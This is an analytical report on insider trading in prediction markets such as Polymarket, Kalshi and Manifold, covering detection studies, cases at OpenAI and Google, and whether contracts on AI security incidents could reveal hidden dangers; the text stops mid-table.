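The basic weakness of any such screen is that it can't tell a lucky or skilled outsider from an insider. Suppose 10,000 outsiders open new accounts and each make one large bet at 20 cents. If the price is accurate, 2,000 of them win. Suppose 100 insiders do the same and 97 win. A screen for new accounts with one large, successful bet would flag 2,097 accounts, and fewer than 5% would belong to insiders. In a small market with few outsiders, the share would be much higher. Researchers seldom know how many accounts of each kind there are, so they usually can't work out how often their flags are right.

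### The accuracy of a skilled minority

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung (2026) asked whether prediction markets are accurate because of the crowd or because of a small group that knows more. They used the full Polymarket record for 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method in detail.

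The researchers kept the events, markets, sizes, prices and times of each account's bets but randomly reversed whether the trader was buying or selling, flipping bets on the same event together. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate what the account would have earned by choosing sides at random. If its real profit beat about 95% of these simulations, they classed the trader as skilled. A lucky payout that random choices could easily have produced therefore didn't count as skill.

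Of all accounts, 3.14% qualified as skilled winners, and their orders predicted both the next price movements and the final outcomes. Another 29% made money without any skill the test could detect, and about 67% lost money. Some accounts would pass the test by luck, so the researchers ran it on one set of events and checked the same accounts on another. Of the skilled accounts, 44% kept that status, compared with roughly 10% of skilled mutual fund managers in similar studies.

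So a minority of traders is mostly responsible for making prices accurate, but this is weak support for letting insiders bet. The test covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events, which excludes a soldier who opens an account, bets on one raid and stops trading. The skilled traders also seem to react quickly to public information. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news site, reports that when the Federal Reserve announced interest rates or companies published earnings, only the skilled group shifted its orders in the right direction within a narrow window around the release. Reacting quickly to announcements does little to reveal undisclosed dangers.

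City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports a separate study by the same four researchers that comes closer to early warning. They found that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of earnings outcomes one day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Insider bets could explain part of the gap, since a company's staff know its earnings before the public does, but so could skilled outsiders who update faster than analysts. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

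Using a different test for insiders, the researchers flagged 1,950 accounts that were new, concentrated on a single event, met minimums for trading and profit, and then became inactive. These accounts made about $15,000 each on average, according to MEXC, or around $29 million in total. That is about a fifth of Mitts and Ofir's estimate. The two teams used different periods and definitions, but the gap still shows how uncertain the scale of insider betting is.

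This second test did well in the one case where its results can be checked. It flagged three accounts in the Venezuelan markets, and the leading account's profit matches the figure in the Van Dyke indictment to the dollar. Nechepurenko points out that the researchers haven't measured how often the flag is right in general, which would require a list of confirmed insiders.

MEXC also reports that the 1,950 accounts moved prices substantially when they traded. This is the best direct support from prediction markets for the premise that insiders move prices. How useful these price movements are as warnings depends on how long before the news the trades came, because a large movement ten minutes before an announcement helps almost nobody.

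### Longshots, and the traders who copy them

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit group of academics and investigators, examined 78,496 "longshot" bets from 12,355 wallets for *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026). The data covered all markets that Polymarket had settled by 5 May 2026. The group defined a longshot as at least $2,500 placed within an hour on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less. It sorted the wallets into 556 "Orcas", 3,278 "Whales", 760 "Bots" and 7,761 "Small Fish".

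The suspected insiders are called Orcas. They bet in fewer than 100 markets and on at most two topics, and won at least 75% of their longshots. The other types are Whales, who trade heavily across many markets, and Bots, which appear to be at least partly automated. The group found 152 Orcas in military markets. These Orcas staked about $2 million on longshots there, won 97.2% of the time on average and made about $8 million, which implies that they paid 20 to 25 cents for contracts that nearly always paid $1. More than half of all Orcas placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account.

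The group chose the wallets for winning, which makes the 97.2% less impressive. A person who makes a single longshot bet at 20 cents has a one-in-five chance of a perfect record. The definition also missed Van Dyke, the clearest case. Gillison reported for Reuters that he is not among the 152 because he built up his position over several days. An insider who had read the study could avoid the Orca label by doing the same.

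The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's earlier *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that 52% of longshot bets on military and defence markets paid off. If prices were right, at most 35% would have. This result is harder to explain by selection because the paper counted every longshot, including the losers. Nieberg reports that the rate is about four times that in other kinds of market. An outsider could also use this finding while a market is still open, since it doesn't depend on knowing who won. A large longshot bet on a military event seems to be a reason to consider the event more likely than its price implies.

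There are innocent explanations for some of the 52%. Many bets concern the same few events, so a handful of surprises can produce hundreds of winning bets. Winning longshots in military markets also cluster shortly before settlement, outnumbering losing ones in five of the last six two-hour periods. Some of these traders may have read a local report of explosions before others did. If most of the rest were insiders, their bets gave the public a few hours' warning at best.

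Other traders seem to watch for possible insider bets. Before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, a trader labeled an Orca bet on military action, and traders labeled a Bot and a Whale then put $200,000 and $100,000 on the same outcome, according to Gillison. The researchers found a similar pattern before the February 2026 strikes, and they interpret the pattern as copying in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*.

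If that is right, copying could solve part of Van Dyke's problem. An insider with $30,000 can't move a busy market, but she may not need to if richer traders follow her within minutes. The size of her bet would then matter less than whether others can see it, which they can on Polymarket's ledger. But the evidence for copying is the order in which the bets arrived, and the later traders might have been responding to the same public signs. Copying doesn't appear to be very profitable either. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while Whales and Bots lost 2% and 1%.

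The group's main worry is that if speculators can spot an insider's bet and act on it in real time, foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies can too. The group's co-founder David Szakonyi told Reuters it would be naive to think that those agencies aren't watching. The Venezuelan government could have looked up the largest holders of "Yes" on the evening of 2 January as easily as Brody did the next morning. The group concludes that only a ban on the most vulnerable kinds of market would deal with the problem.

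The researchers object to military bets because the bets might warn people in time, and supporters of AI markets want insiders to bet for the same reason. The difference is who benefits from the warning. If a model's weights have been stolen, the public and the government benefit from knowing, but the thief can also learn from a sudden rise in the contract's price that someone inside the company has noticed.

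### Measuring how much the price moved before the news

Maksym Nechepurenko, a researcher at a company in Dubai, has tried to measure what readers of a price could have learned early. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an information leakage score for a settled contract:

score = (price when the news broke − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

A contract's final price is $1 or nothing. If it opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents when the news breaks and pays out $1, the score is 40/80, or 0.5, because half of the movement came before the news. A score of zero means the price was no closer to its final value when the news broke than at the open, and a negative score means it had moved the wrong way.

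About 87.5% of the documented insider cases involve contracts with a deadline, such as "Will the US strike Iran by 28 February?". For these, the score uses the price one minute before the event became public. To avoid misleading results, the opening price must be between 10 and 90 cents, the total movement must be at least 5 cents, and the score must change little if the assumed time of the news shifts slightly.

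The Maduro contract shows why the last condition matters. Van Dyke's average price, 7.4 cents, can serve as a rough starting point in place of the opening price. If the public learned of the raid from Trump's post at 4:21 AM, the price had already moved about a third of the way from there to $1. If people in Caracas had made the raid public by 1:15 AM, the price had moved at most 6% of the way before the news was out. So the same trades could be evidence of a substantial early warning or of almost none.

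Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, applied the score to 12,708 Polymarket contracts from October 2020 to April 2026. They concerned military action, company announcements and regulators' decisions, where insiders are most likely to have an advantage. Very few contracts had the necessary data:

| Step | Contracts |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates in the three categories | 12,708 |
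| Contracts with a score | 88 |
| Contracts whose score held up when the assumed time of the news changed | 12 |
| Contracts from documented insider cases | 32 |
| Documented insider contracts with a score | 1 |

Only one documented case received a score, a contract on whether US regulators would approve a Bitcoin investment fund. It scored 0.012, meaning that about 1% of the price movement came before the news. Another 14 documented contracts were excluded because terms such as "strike" or "custody" left it unclear exactly when the event had happened. Events were hard to date in general. Nechepurenko used a language model with web search to find the dates, and a second, independent check agreed on the exact day only 57.8% of the time.

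Among the 88 contracts, the median score was negative in each of six groups, from −0.88 to −0.16, meaning that the typical contract's price was further from the truth just before the event than when trading began. This is partly because a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline loses value each day that nothing happens, so its price tends to be low when the event finally comes. After Nechepurenko corrected for this, the score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 rose from −0.21 to about zero, while the score for regulatory announcements stayed at about −0.8. Neither result suggests that insiders were regularly pushing prices towards the truth in advance. But few of the 88 contracts are known to have attracted insiders, so the medians don't show what happens when insiders do bet.

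*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) looked more closely at 18 contracts on the 2026 conflict with Iran, but could score only one. That contract, on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April, drew $269 million in trades. It opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents just before 3 April, when special operations troops entered the country in connection with a downed F-15E fighter. Its score was 0.113, meaning that about 11% of the price movement came before the troops entered. The price had fallen over the previous 24 hours and was flat in the last two, whereas a rush of insiders would have pushed it up.

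After the troops went in, the price fell further. Traders doubted that the operation counted under the contract's rules, and by 8 April "Yes" cost about a fifth of a cent. Anyone following the price would have concluded, nearly a week after the event, that it hadn't happened. The contract settled as "Yes" shortly after midnight on 9 April.

Nobody has measured what share of suspected insider trades moved a price early enough to be useful. Researchers would need trades known to come from insiders, a reliable record of when each piece of news became public, and complete price records from each trade to the news. There are still few court cases that could confirm insiders, and Nechepurenko's work shows that reliable news times and complete price records are often missing.

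The known lead times are mostly short. Van Dyke began buying four days before the raid but bought more than half of his shares less than eight hours before the announcement. Magamyman started 71 minutes ahead, and Nieberg reports longshot bets by Orcas about 48 hours before the 2026 strikes on Iran. A military insider has good reason to wait, because plans for a raid can change until the last moment. An engineer who has discovered a theft of model weights, by contrast, has to guess only when, or whether, her company will admit it. She could start buying months ahead, though her money would be tied up for that long.

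## What AI company insiders have bet on

People in the AI industry have bet on secrets too. In the best-documented case, in May 2023, a handful of them bet play money on the upcoming publication of a warning about AI. Later cases involve real money, and one has led to criminal charges.

### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, someone who knew it was coming had opened a market on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by 31 May. The market was on Manifold, a website where anyone can write a question for others to bet on. Users bet in mana, a play currency then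 worth about a cent per unit.

Like every market on the site, this one opened at 50%. Traders who had seen no sign of a statement quickly pushed it down to 10%. A regular user called Firstuserhere then began buying "Yes" in bets of around 300 mana, or $3. The market had so little liquidity that each bet made the price jump, and other traders pushed it back down each time. The market's creator, called Quinesweeper, started buying on 21 May. Two days later a user called Hyperion, who had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, told two other users about them, and all three bought heavily.

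Other traders noticed, and some suspected insiders. Others feared that Quinesweeper, a newcomer, planned to buy "Yes" and then settle the market as "Yes" whatever happened. Manifold's staff had to promise to correct a false ruling. For a while, traders had difficulty telling an honest signal from fraud.

The insiders then made the market price harder to interpret. Hyperion's group posted the same joke text in the comments, other users copied it, and buying "Yes" became a running joke. Some traders concluded that there was no statement and that the price was high only because people were having fun. The group's motive isn't clear, but it may have wanted to keep the shares cheap or protect the Center for AI Safety's secret. According to Firstuserhere, a few insiders also agreed not to bid above 55%, so that they could keep buying without giving themselves away.

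Their ceiling of 55% was exactly halfway between 10% and certainty, which is as far as a lone insider moves the price in Kyle's model. The match is probably a coincidence, since the price was already around 50%. But by agreeing not to compete, the group behaved much as a lone insider would.

Jack, the site's top trader, read the market more carefully than anyone else but still lost on it. He was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. He saw that Firstuserhere would buy "Yes" at up to 90% in two companion markets, with deadlines at the end of June and July, but only at up to 30 to 40% in the May one. He concluded that the statement was real but its date uncertain, put the chance of publication by 31 May at 55%, and bought "No" for May and "Yes" for the later months. The later bets recovered only part of his loss. He had read Firstuserhere correctly at first, when Firstuserhere suspected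 that a letter existed but didn't know when it would appear. Firstuserhere later learned the date from other traders, stopped commenting and went on buying, while people still relied on his earlier assurance that he had no inside information.

On the morning of 30 May the price stood at 59%. The writer Katja Grace had signed the statement and heard a rumour about the hour of its release. She stayed up refreshing the page and bet only when she saw the statement become public. Her first trade took the price to 92%. By the score that Nechepurenko uses for Polymarket, 54% of the movement from 10% to certainty came before the news, or 18% if the movement is measured from Manifold's automatic opening price of 50%. Nechepurenko's scores for two Polymarket contracts were 1% and 11%. The Manifold market's small size probably explains most of the difference, because insiders could move the price noticeably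 with a few dollars. Several outsiders also worked out about a week ahead that a statement was coming.

The Center for AI Safety asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because it was still collecting signatures and preparing its approach to the press. Quinesweeper sold his shares, which made the price dip, and asked Manifold on 23 May whether it would delete a market at an organisation's request. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect information, and suggested ways to attract less attention. Quinesweeper took the market off the site's public lists, hid some comments and changed his display name. Users found this so odd that they shared links to the market and talked about it more.

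Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said afterwards that the market had created an unnecessary risk. He accepted that it gave people a better idea of whether a letter was coming, but argued that rushing out a letter in response would have left the public worse informed overall. The market rewarded the leak even though the Center was trying to publicise a danger, not conceal one, and needed a few days of secrecy to do that well.

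The case supports the premise that insiders will bet, even when the prize is worth at most a few hundred dollars to almost all of them. The non-financial motives Hanson listed fit these people better than greed does. But none of them was risking prosecution, and it's unclear how many were risking a job. Hyperion advised other users to assume that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets.

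### Release dates, a chief executive and a list of celebrities

The secrets involved in real-money betting have been more commercial. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reprints part of a February 2026 Wired report, gives the fullest account of the OpenAI case. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff in an internal message that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets.

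The same report includes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, the model GPT-5 and the company's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Like other such screens, the analysis may also have flagged some lucky outsiders.

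The browser bets are the most suspicious. In the 40 hours before the browser's launch in 2025, 13 wallets with no history appeared and together staked $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Thirteen strangers are unlikely to have risked that much on the same guess, though one person may have opened several of the wallets. The Altman bet is easier to explain without inside information. Two days after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000, and never bet from it again. Newspapers were by then reporting talks about his return, so a reader could have made the same bet.

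The case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer based in Switzerland, is much better documented. Each December Google publishes Year in Search, its lists of the year's top searches. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo looked up the 2025 results in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential". Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, under the name AlphaRaccoon, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. His bets covered at least 23 contracts, according to the CFTC's release on its parallel complaint, republished by Mondo Visione (2026). One contract was on who would be the year's most-searched person. Spagnuolo bet on the singer d4vd when the price implied a near-zero chance, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer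 charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo on 27 May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. He entered no plea at his first hearing and has since moved to dismiss the case. Google put him on leave and said betting on such information was a serious breach of its policies. It also said the tool was open to all its employees.

If Spagnuolo held his shares until settlement and nearly all of them won, he paid about 70 cents for each dollar he collected. So most of the money probably went on outcomes that other traders already thought likely, with a few longshots such as d4vd adding to the profit. He allegedly staked 80 times what Van Dyke spent on the Maduro raid, so even a salaried engineer may have enough money to move a busy market. He also started betting seven weeks before Google announced the results, whereas the known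 military insiders mostly bought in the last days or hours.

The table sorts the cases by the secret involved and includes the bets on GPT-5.2 that The Information reported. Of the bettors it lists, only the Manifold traders and the dismissed employee have been shown to be insiders.

| Case | What the bets gave away | Money involved | Kind of secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold traders, May 2023 | A statement on AI risk was coming | Play money | Publication date |
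| New wallet, November 2023 | Altman would return to OpenAI | $16,000 profit | Who runs the company |
| 13 new wallets, 2025 | OpenAI's browser was about to launch | $309,486 staked | Release date |
| Four accounts, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 was about to launch | $13,000 profit | Release date |
| Google engineer, October to December 2025 | Who topped the year's searches | $1.2 million profit | Ranking |
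| Dismissed OpenAI employee, reported February 2026 | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

No bet in the table is known to have disclosed a safety problem. The dismissed employee's bets might have, but they were more likely about product launches. The Manifold market concerned a warning about AI, but it revealed only when an organisation would publish an opinion that many of the signatories already held. The Altman bet comes closest to a matter of oversight, since the board had said that he was not consistently candid with it. Someone who followed the price would have learned that he might return, but not why the board had lost confidence in him.

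### Why no danger has come out

One explanation is that nobody had a contract to buy. The AI contracts that attract money are mostly about launches. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. A contract on whether Google would release its Gemini 3.0 Flash model by 15 December 2025 attracted 1,171 traders and $2 million, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket. Its rules counted only a release to the general public, so Google could have used the model internally for months without affecting the outcome. A danger might first appear during that internal use. Other company contracts on the exchanges cover chief executives' departures and quarterly figures, such as how many restaurants a chain has opened. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) puts company and financial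 markets together at about 1% of Kalshi's trading.

The lack of contracts can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can write a question on Manifold. An engineer who knew of a break-in at her company could have opened a market on it for almost nothing, as Quinesweeper did for the statement. But she would have won only play money, and writing the question would have revealed to her employer that somebody knew.

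The people who know of dangers may not be the people who bet. Staff may see a bet on a launch date as a harmless perk, because the news will be public within days and nobody gets hurt, but few would see a bet on a concealed security failure that way. An engineer who is frightened by what she has found may also want to explain it to a colleague, a regulator or a reporter, which she can't do by betting. She would also be easier to find, because perhaps a dozen people see a particular test result, whereas every Google employee could open the tool that Spagnuolo allegedly used, and investigators still traced the account. The four accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 made a little over $3,000 each, which is too little to justify losing a job at OpenAI, and a bet on a danger would have to pay much more to be worth the higher chance of being caught.

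The remaining possibility, that AI companies have had no dangerous secrets to bet on, is hard to believe. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from the New York Times. Many employees therefore knew of a security failure about fifteen months before the public did. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so this was far less serious than a theft of model weights, but an early warning would have been useful.

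On balance, the missing contracts explain most of this record. They would be enough to produce it even if every AI company had many employees who knew something alarming and were willing to bet on it. The record therefore can't show how those employees would behave if the contracts existed. Someone could find out fairly cheaply by funding a few contracts on security incidents and test results and waiting for bets. But an employee who bought one now would probably break both her employer's rules and the exchange's.

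### What employers and exchanges now forbid

Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 few of the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others it asked had an explicit rule on such trading. OpenAI was an exception. It had updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information before it dismissed the employee. Google had no comment, although outsiders already suspected that somebody had traded on the Year in Search results.

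Companies have since moved in the same direction, but their rules differ. OpenAI and United Airlines bar only bets in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026), while the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars staff from any position connected to the company. Smith & Wesson's rule is simpler to enforce because the company has to show only that an employee placed a bet, whereas OpenAI also has to show what the employee knew. OpenAI's rule lets staff bet on a hunch about their own company but not on what they know, so it allows only the bets least likely to inform the public.

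Rules on share dealing don't fill the gap. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic was considering whether to make all employees sell their shares through plans fixed in advance. Intelligize points out that such a plan would not cover an employee's bets on a model's release date. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported that Apple went further that month, with a filing that restricts participation by both employees and contractors. None of the rules these outlets describe makes an exception for a bet that would expose a danger.

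The exchanges used to be more welcoming to insiders. In a 2025 interview quoted by Gizmodo, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said that the site created a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information and illegal tips, and in April it said that insider trading had no place there. The law firm Venable, in *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), interprets the exchanges' changes as an attempt to match what regulators expect and what legislators may soon require. On 18 May a Kalshi employee told Bloomberg Law that corporate insider trading was "exceedingly rare if it happens at all". Nine days later prosecutors charged Spagnuolo over his bets on Polymarket. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026)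 identifies this as the first such case against a public company's employee.

Kalshi announced its own employer checks on 9 June. The exchange now scores each proposed contract for insider-trading potential and national security sensitivity before listing it. Anyone who wants to trade a high-risk contract must first state where they work, and Kalshi can block them on that basis, giving the example of a Google employee who tries to trade on Google. The exchange takes the trader's word unless it opens an investigation, according to Miami Herald's *Kalshi imposes stark new rule for certain traders* (2026). An insider can therefore lie or ask a friend to bet for her. The check may still deter people who would otherwise tell themselves that they were doing nothing wrong. Kalshi says that in the first quarter of 2026 its screening tools blocked more than 100 potential insider trades and that it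 opened more than 150 investigations, five of which led to disciplinary action.

A contract on stolen model weights would probably score as high-risk on both counts, so Kalshi's check would keep out the affected company's employees, the people most likely to know about a theft.

Kalshi has also partnered with Comply, a compliance technology firm, so employers can monitor their staff's bets, according to HR Brew's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. Kalshi's chief compliance officer, Sudhir Jain, argues that employers without this data can only tell staff not to trade at all. An AI company could use it to permit some bets and forbid others, which is roughly what a lawful scheme for informed betting would need. But the company would then see which engineer had bet on a break-in, and when, and betting appealed to her because she wouldn't have to come forward.

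## Which AI dangers a contract could cover

No known bet by an insider has exposed an AI danger, most likely because of a lack of suitable contracts. A contract on human extinction could never work because nobody could spend the winnings, and winnings after a lesser catastrophe may be worth very little. Contracts on smaller events avoid this problem, but somebody has to define the event and rule on whether it happened.

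### The most a buyer will pay

Suppose a trader puts the probability of a catastrophe at *p*. Afterwards a dollar would be worth to her only a fraction *s* of its normal value, because there would be less to buy or because the exchange might not survive to pay her. She can buy a contract for *q* dollars that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. If it doesn't, she loses *q*. If it does, she gains 1 − *q* dollars, each worth only *s*. She breaks even when

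p × s × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q

Solving for *q* gives the most she will pay:

q = ps/(ps + 1 − p)

When money keeps its value, *s* is 1 and the ceiling is *p*. The table shows the ceiling when she thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance.

| Value of a dollar after the event | Most she will pay |
| --- | --- |
| Twice its normal value | 18 cents |
| Its normal value | 10 cents |
| Half its normal value | 5.3 cents |
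| 5% of its normal value | 0.55 cents |
| Nothing (extinction) | Nothing |

The first row might describe a cyberattack that costs a worker her job while the shops stay open. She would pay more for that contract than the odds justify, as the insurer would for cover against stolen model weights.

Outsiders who see the price have to guess *s*. A price of 0.55 cents could come from a trader who believes in a 10% chance and expects money to keep 5% of its value, one who believes in a 0.55% chance and expects money to keep all its value, or one who believes in a 36% chance and expects money to keep 1%. Changes in the price are still informative as long as *s* is above zero. If *s* is 5% and an insider learns that the chance is 60% and not 10%, the most she would pay rises nearly thirteenfold, from 0.55 cents to 7 cents, although most people would still read 7 cents as "probably not".

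In a market on human extinction, people who bet "No" have nothing to fear from being wrong, because they would be dead. Manifold has many such markets, with questions like "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" *The curve of AI death*, a post proposing a replacement for them, compares them to opinion polls. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from inside the forecasting group Sentinel, has seen traders joke that betting against extinction earns free internet points.

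Changing the payout doesn't help. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares two assets that pay out on the same future date. If payouts after extinction are worth nothing, the risk of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion, so the ratio between them depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. An event contract and a government bond can be such a pair, so the contract's price relative to the bond doesn't reflect the chance of extinction, however the exchange words the contract. Only a trade of money now for money later can reveal that chance, so the two main ways around the problem are loans and interest rates.

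### The cost of waiting

When a contract takes years to settle, its price can stay above the probability traders assign to the event, as with the two-year contract on stolen weights. The gap grows with the length of the wait. If a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a "No" contract certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only about 78 cents to her today, so "Yes" can stay near 22 cents even when the true probability is zero.

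The same arithmetic creates a range of prices at which a trader won't bet, whatever probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *p*, she will pay at most 78*p* cents for "Yes" and will bet against it only if it costs more than 22 + 78*p* cents. If "Yes" is offered at 22 cents and an insider learns that the true chance is 25%, the contract is worth only about 20 cents to her, so she has no reason to buy unless she expects to resell it soon. If she doesn't buy, the price won't reveal her information to the public.

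Interest on stakes narrows the gap. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US customers whose balance averages at least $250, though it can change the rate at any time. At that rate, a five-year wait costs a trader about 1.5% a year instead of 5%. A "No" that is certain to pay $1 is then worth about 93 cents, which leaves a gap of about 7 cents. Under its published terms in March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on only 13 listed events, which covered elections, the fates of five national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None was about AI, so a five-year AI contract there would have kept the full gap.

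A shorter deadline also helps, since a one-year contract without interest leaves a gap of under 5 cents. Exchanges often list the same question with several deadlines, which Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*. Polymarket's question on when the US would strike Iran had 63 deadlines. A week before the February 2026 strike, the contract for 28 February cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March 63 cents and the one for 31 December 75 cents. The first price alone would have made a strike seem unlikely, even though the later contracts suggested one within the year. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerns timing.

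A ladder of contracts with different deadlines would suit the security engineer who knows about a theft but not when it will become public. She could buy only the contract with the latest deadline. But traders would have to spread their money over several contracts.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects extinction can still profit from a bet on it if the other side pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 without repaying it.

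This is in effect a loan at 5.5% a year after inflation, and the implied chance that Caplan won't be repaid depends on what he could have earned elsewhere. At 2% after inflation, his $100 would have grown to $129 over the 13 years, so he breaks even with a 65% chance of getting the $200 and a 35% chance of not getting it. At 5%, the money would have grown to $189, and the implied chance of not being repaid falls to about 6%. Both figures include the chance that Yudkowsky survives and doesn't pay.

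Such a bet doesn't suit an insider who wants to stay anonymous. An exchange protects itself by taking each trader's full stake at the start. If it made her deposit the $200 she might owe, she would lock up $200 to receive $100, and she couldn't spend the money before the end. Without a deposit, the lender has to trust her, which means knowing who she is. A loan agreed between two people also doesn't produce a public price.

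She could instead borrow from a bank. *The curve of AI death* reports that Tyler Cowen, another economist, has argued that people who fear AI would take on debt if they were sincere. The post objects that heavy borrowing is a bad bet even for someone who expects advanced AI soon, because it does lasting damage in every future where the borrower survives. That seems right. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still expects a 70% chance of having to repay, so her modest debts are little evidence of what she believes.

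### Reading risk from interest rates

If many people expected extinction and borrowed or stopped saving, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to estimate what investors believe about AI. They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, *g* is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how much people want to smooth their spending over time. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to die before then. So AI that brought explosive growth or threatened extinction would raise *r*.

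An earlier essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish sets σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, so a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift the real rate from 3% to 31%. The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who bet on higher rates could make a lot of money.

The evidence for the growth half of the argument is reasonable. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. For the extinction half, Chow and colleagues had to rely on studies of individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish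 college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they involve a personal risk rather than one shared by everyone.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth is "not really one thing", which makes its effect on saving harder to predict. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and finds that this could push one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. A high rate could therefore reflect hope, fear or competition for wealth. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that a disaster short of extinction may lower rates, because frightened people save more.

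Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields, the returns that buyers earn by holding bonds, changed around 30 major AI model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around these releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected human-level AI sooner.

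On the simplest version of the theory, yields should have risen. In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to think extreme outcomes less likely each time AI advanced faster than expected. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that investors needn't have become gloomier about AI. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise the argument, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights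 anyone can download.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated what AI means for interest rates. But interest rates could never reveal one insider's secret. An engineer with $100,000 can double the price of a small event contract but can't visibly move the market for US government debt. Even if thousands of AI researchers stopped saving out of fear, nobody could distinguish the effect on interest rates from that of a change in tax policy.

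### Proxy events

A contract on a proxy event, such as a company confirming a break-in, delaying a model or receiving a regulator's notice, avoids the payout problem because money keeps its value after the event. Such events can also happen soon enough to keep the cost of waiting for a payout small. It is less clear how much they reveal about the underlying danger.

A good proxy is an event that is likely if the danger exists and unlikely if it doesn't. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious hidden problem. The table gives illustrative figures for three proxies, along with the prices to expect if traders knew only these averages.

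| Event | Chance if there is a hidden problem | Chance if there isn't | Price without inside knowledge | Chance of a hidden problem once the event happens |
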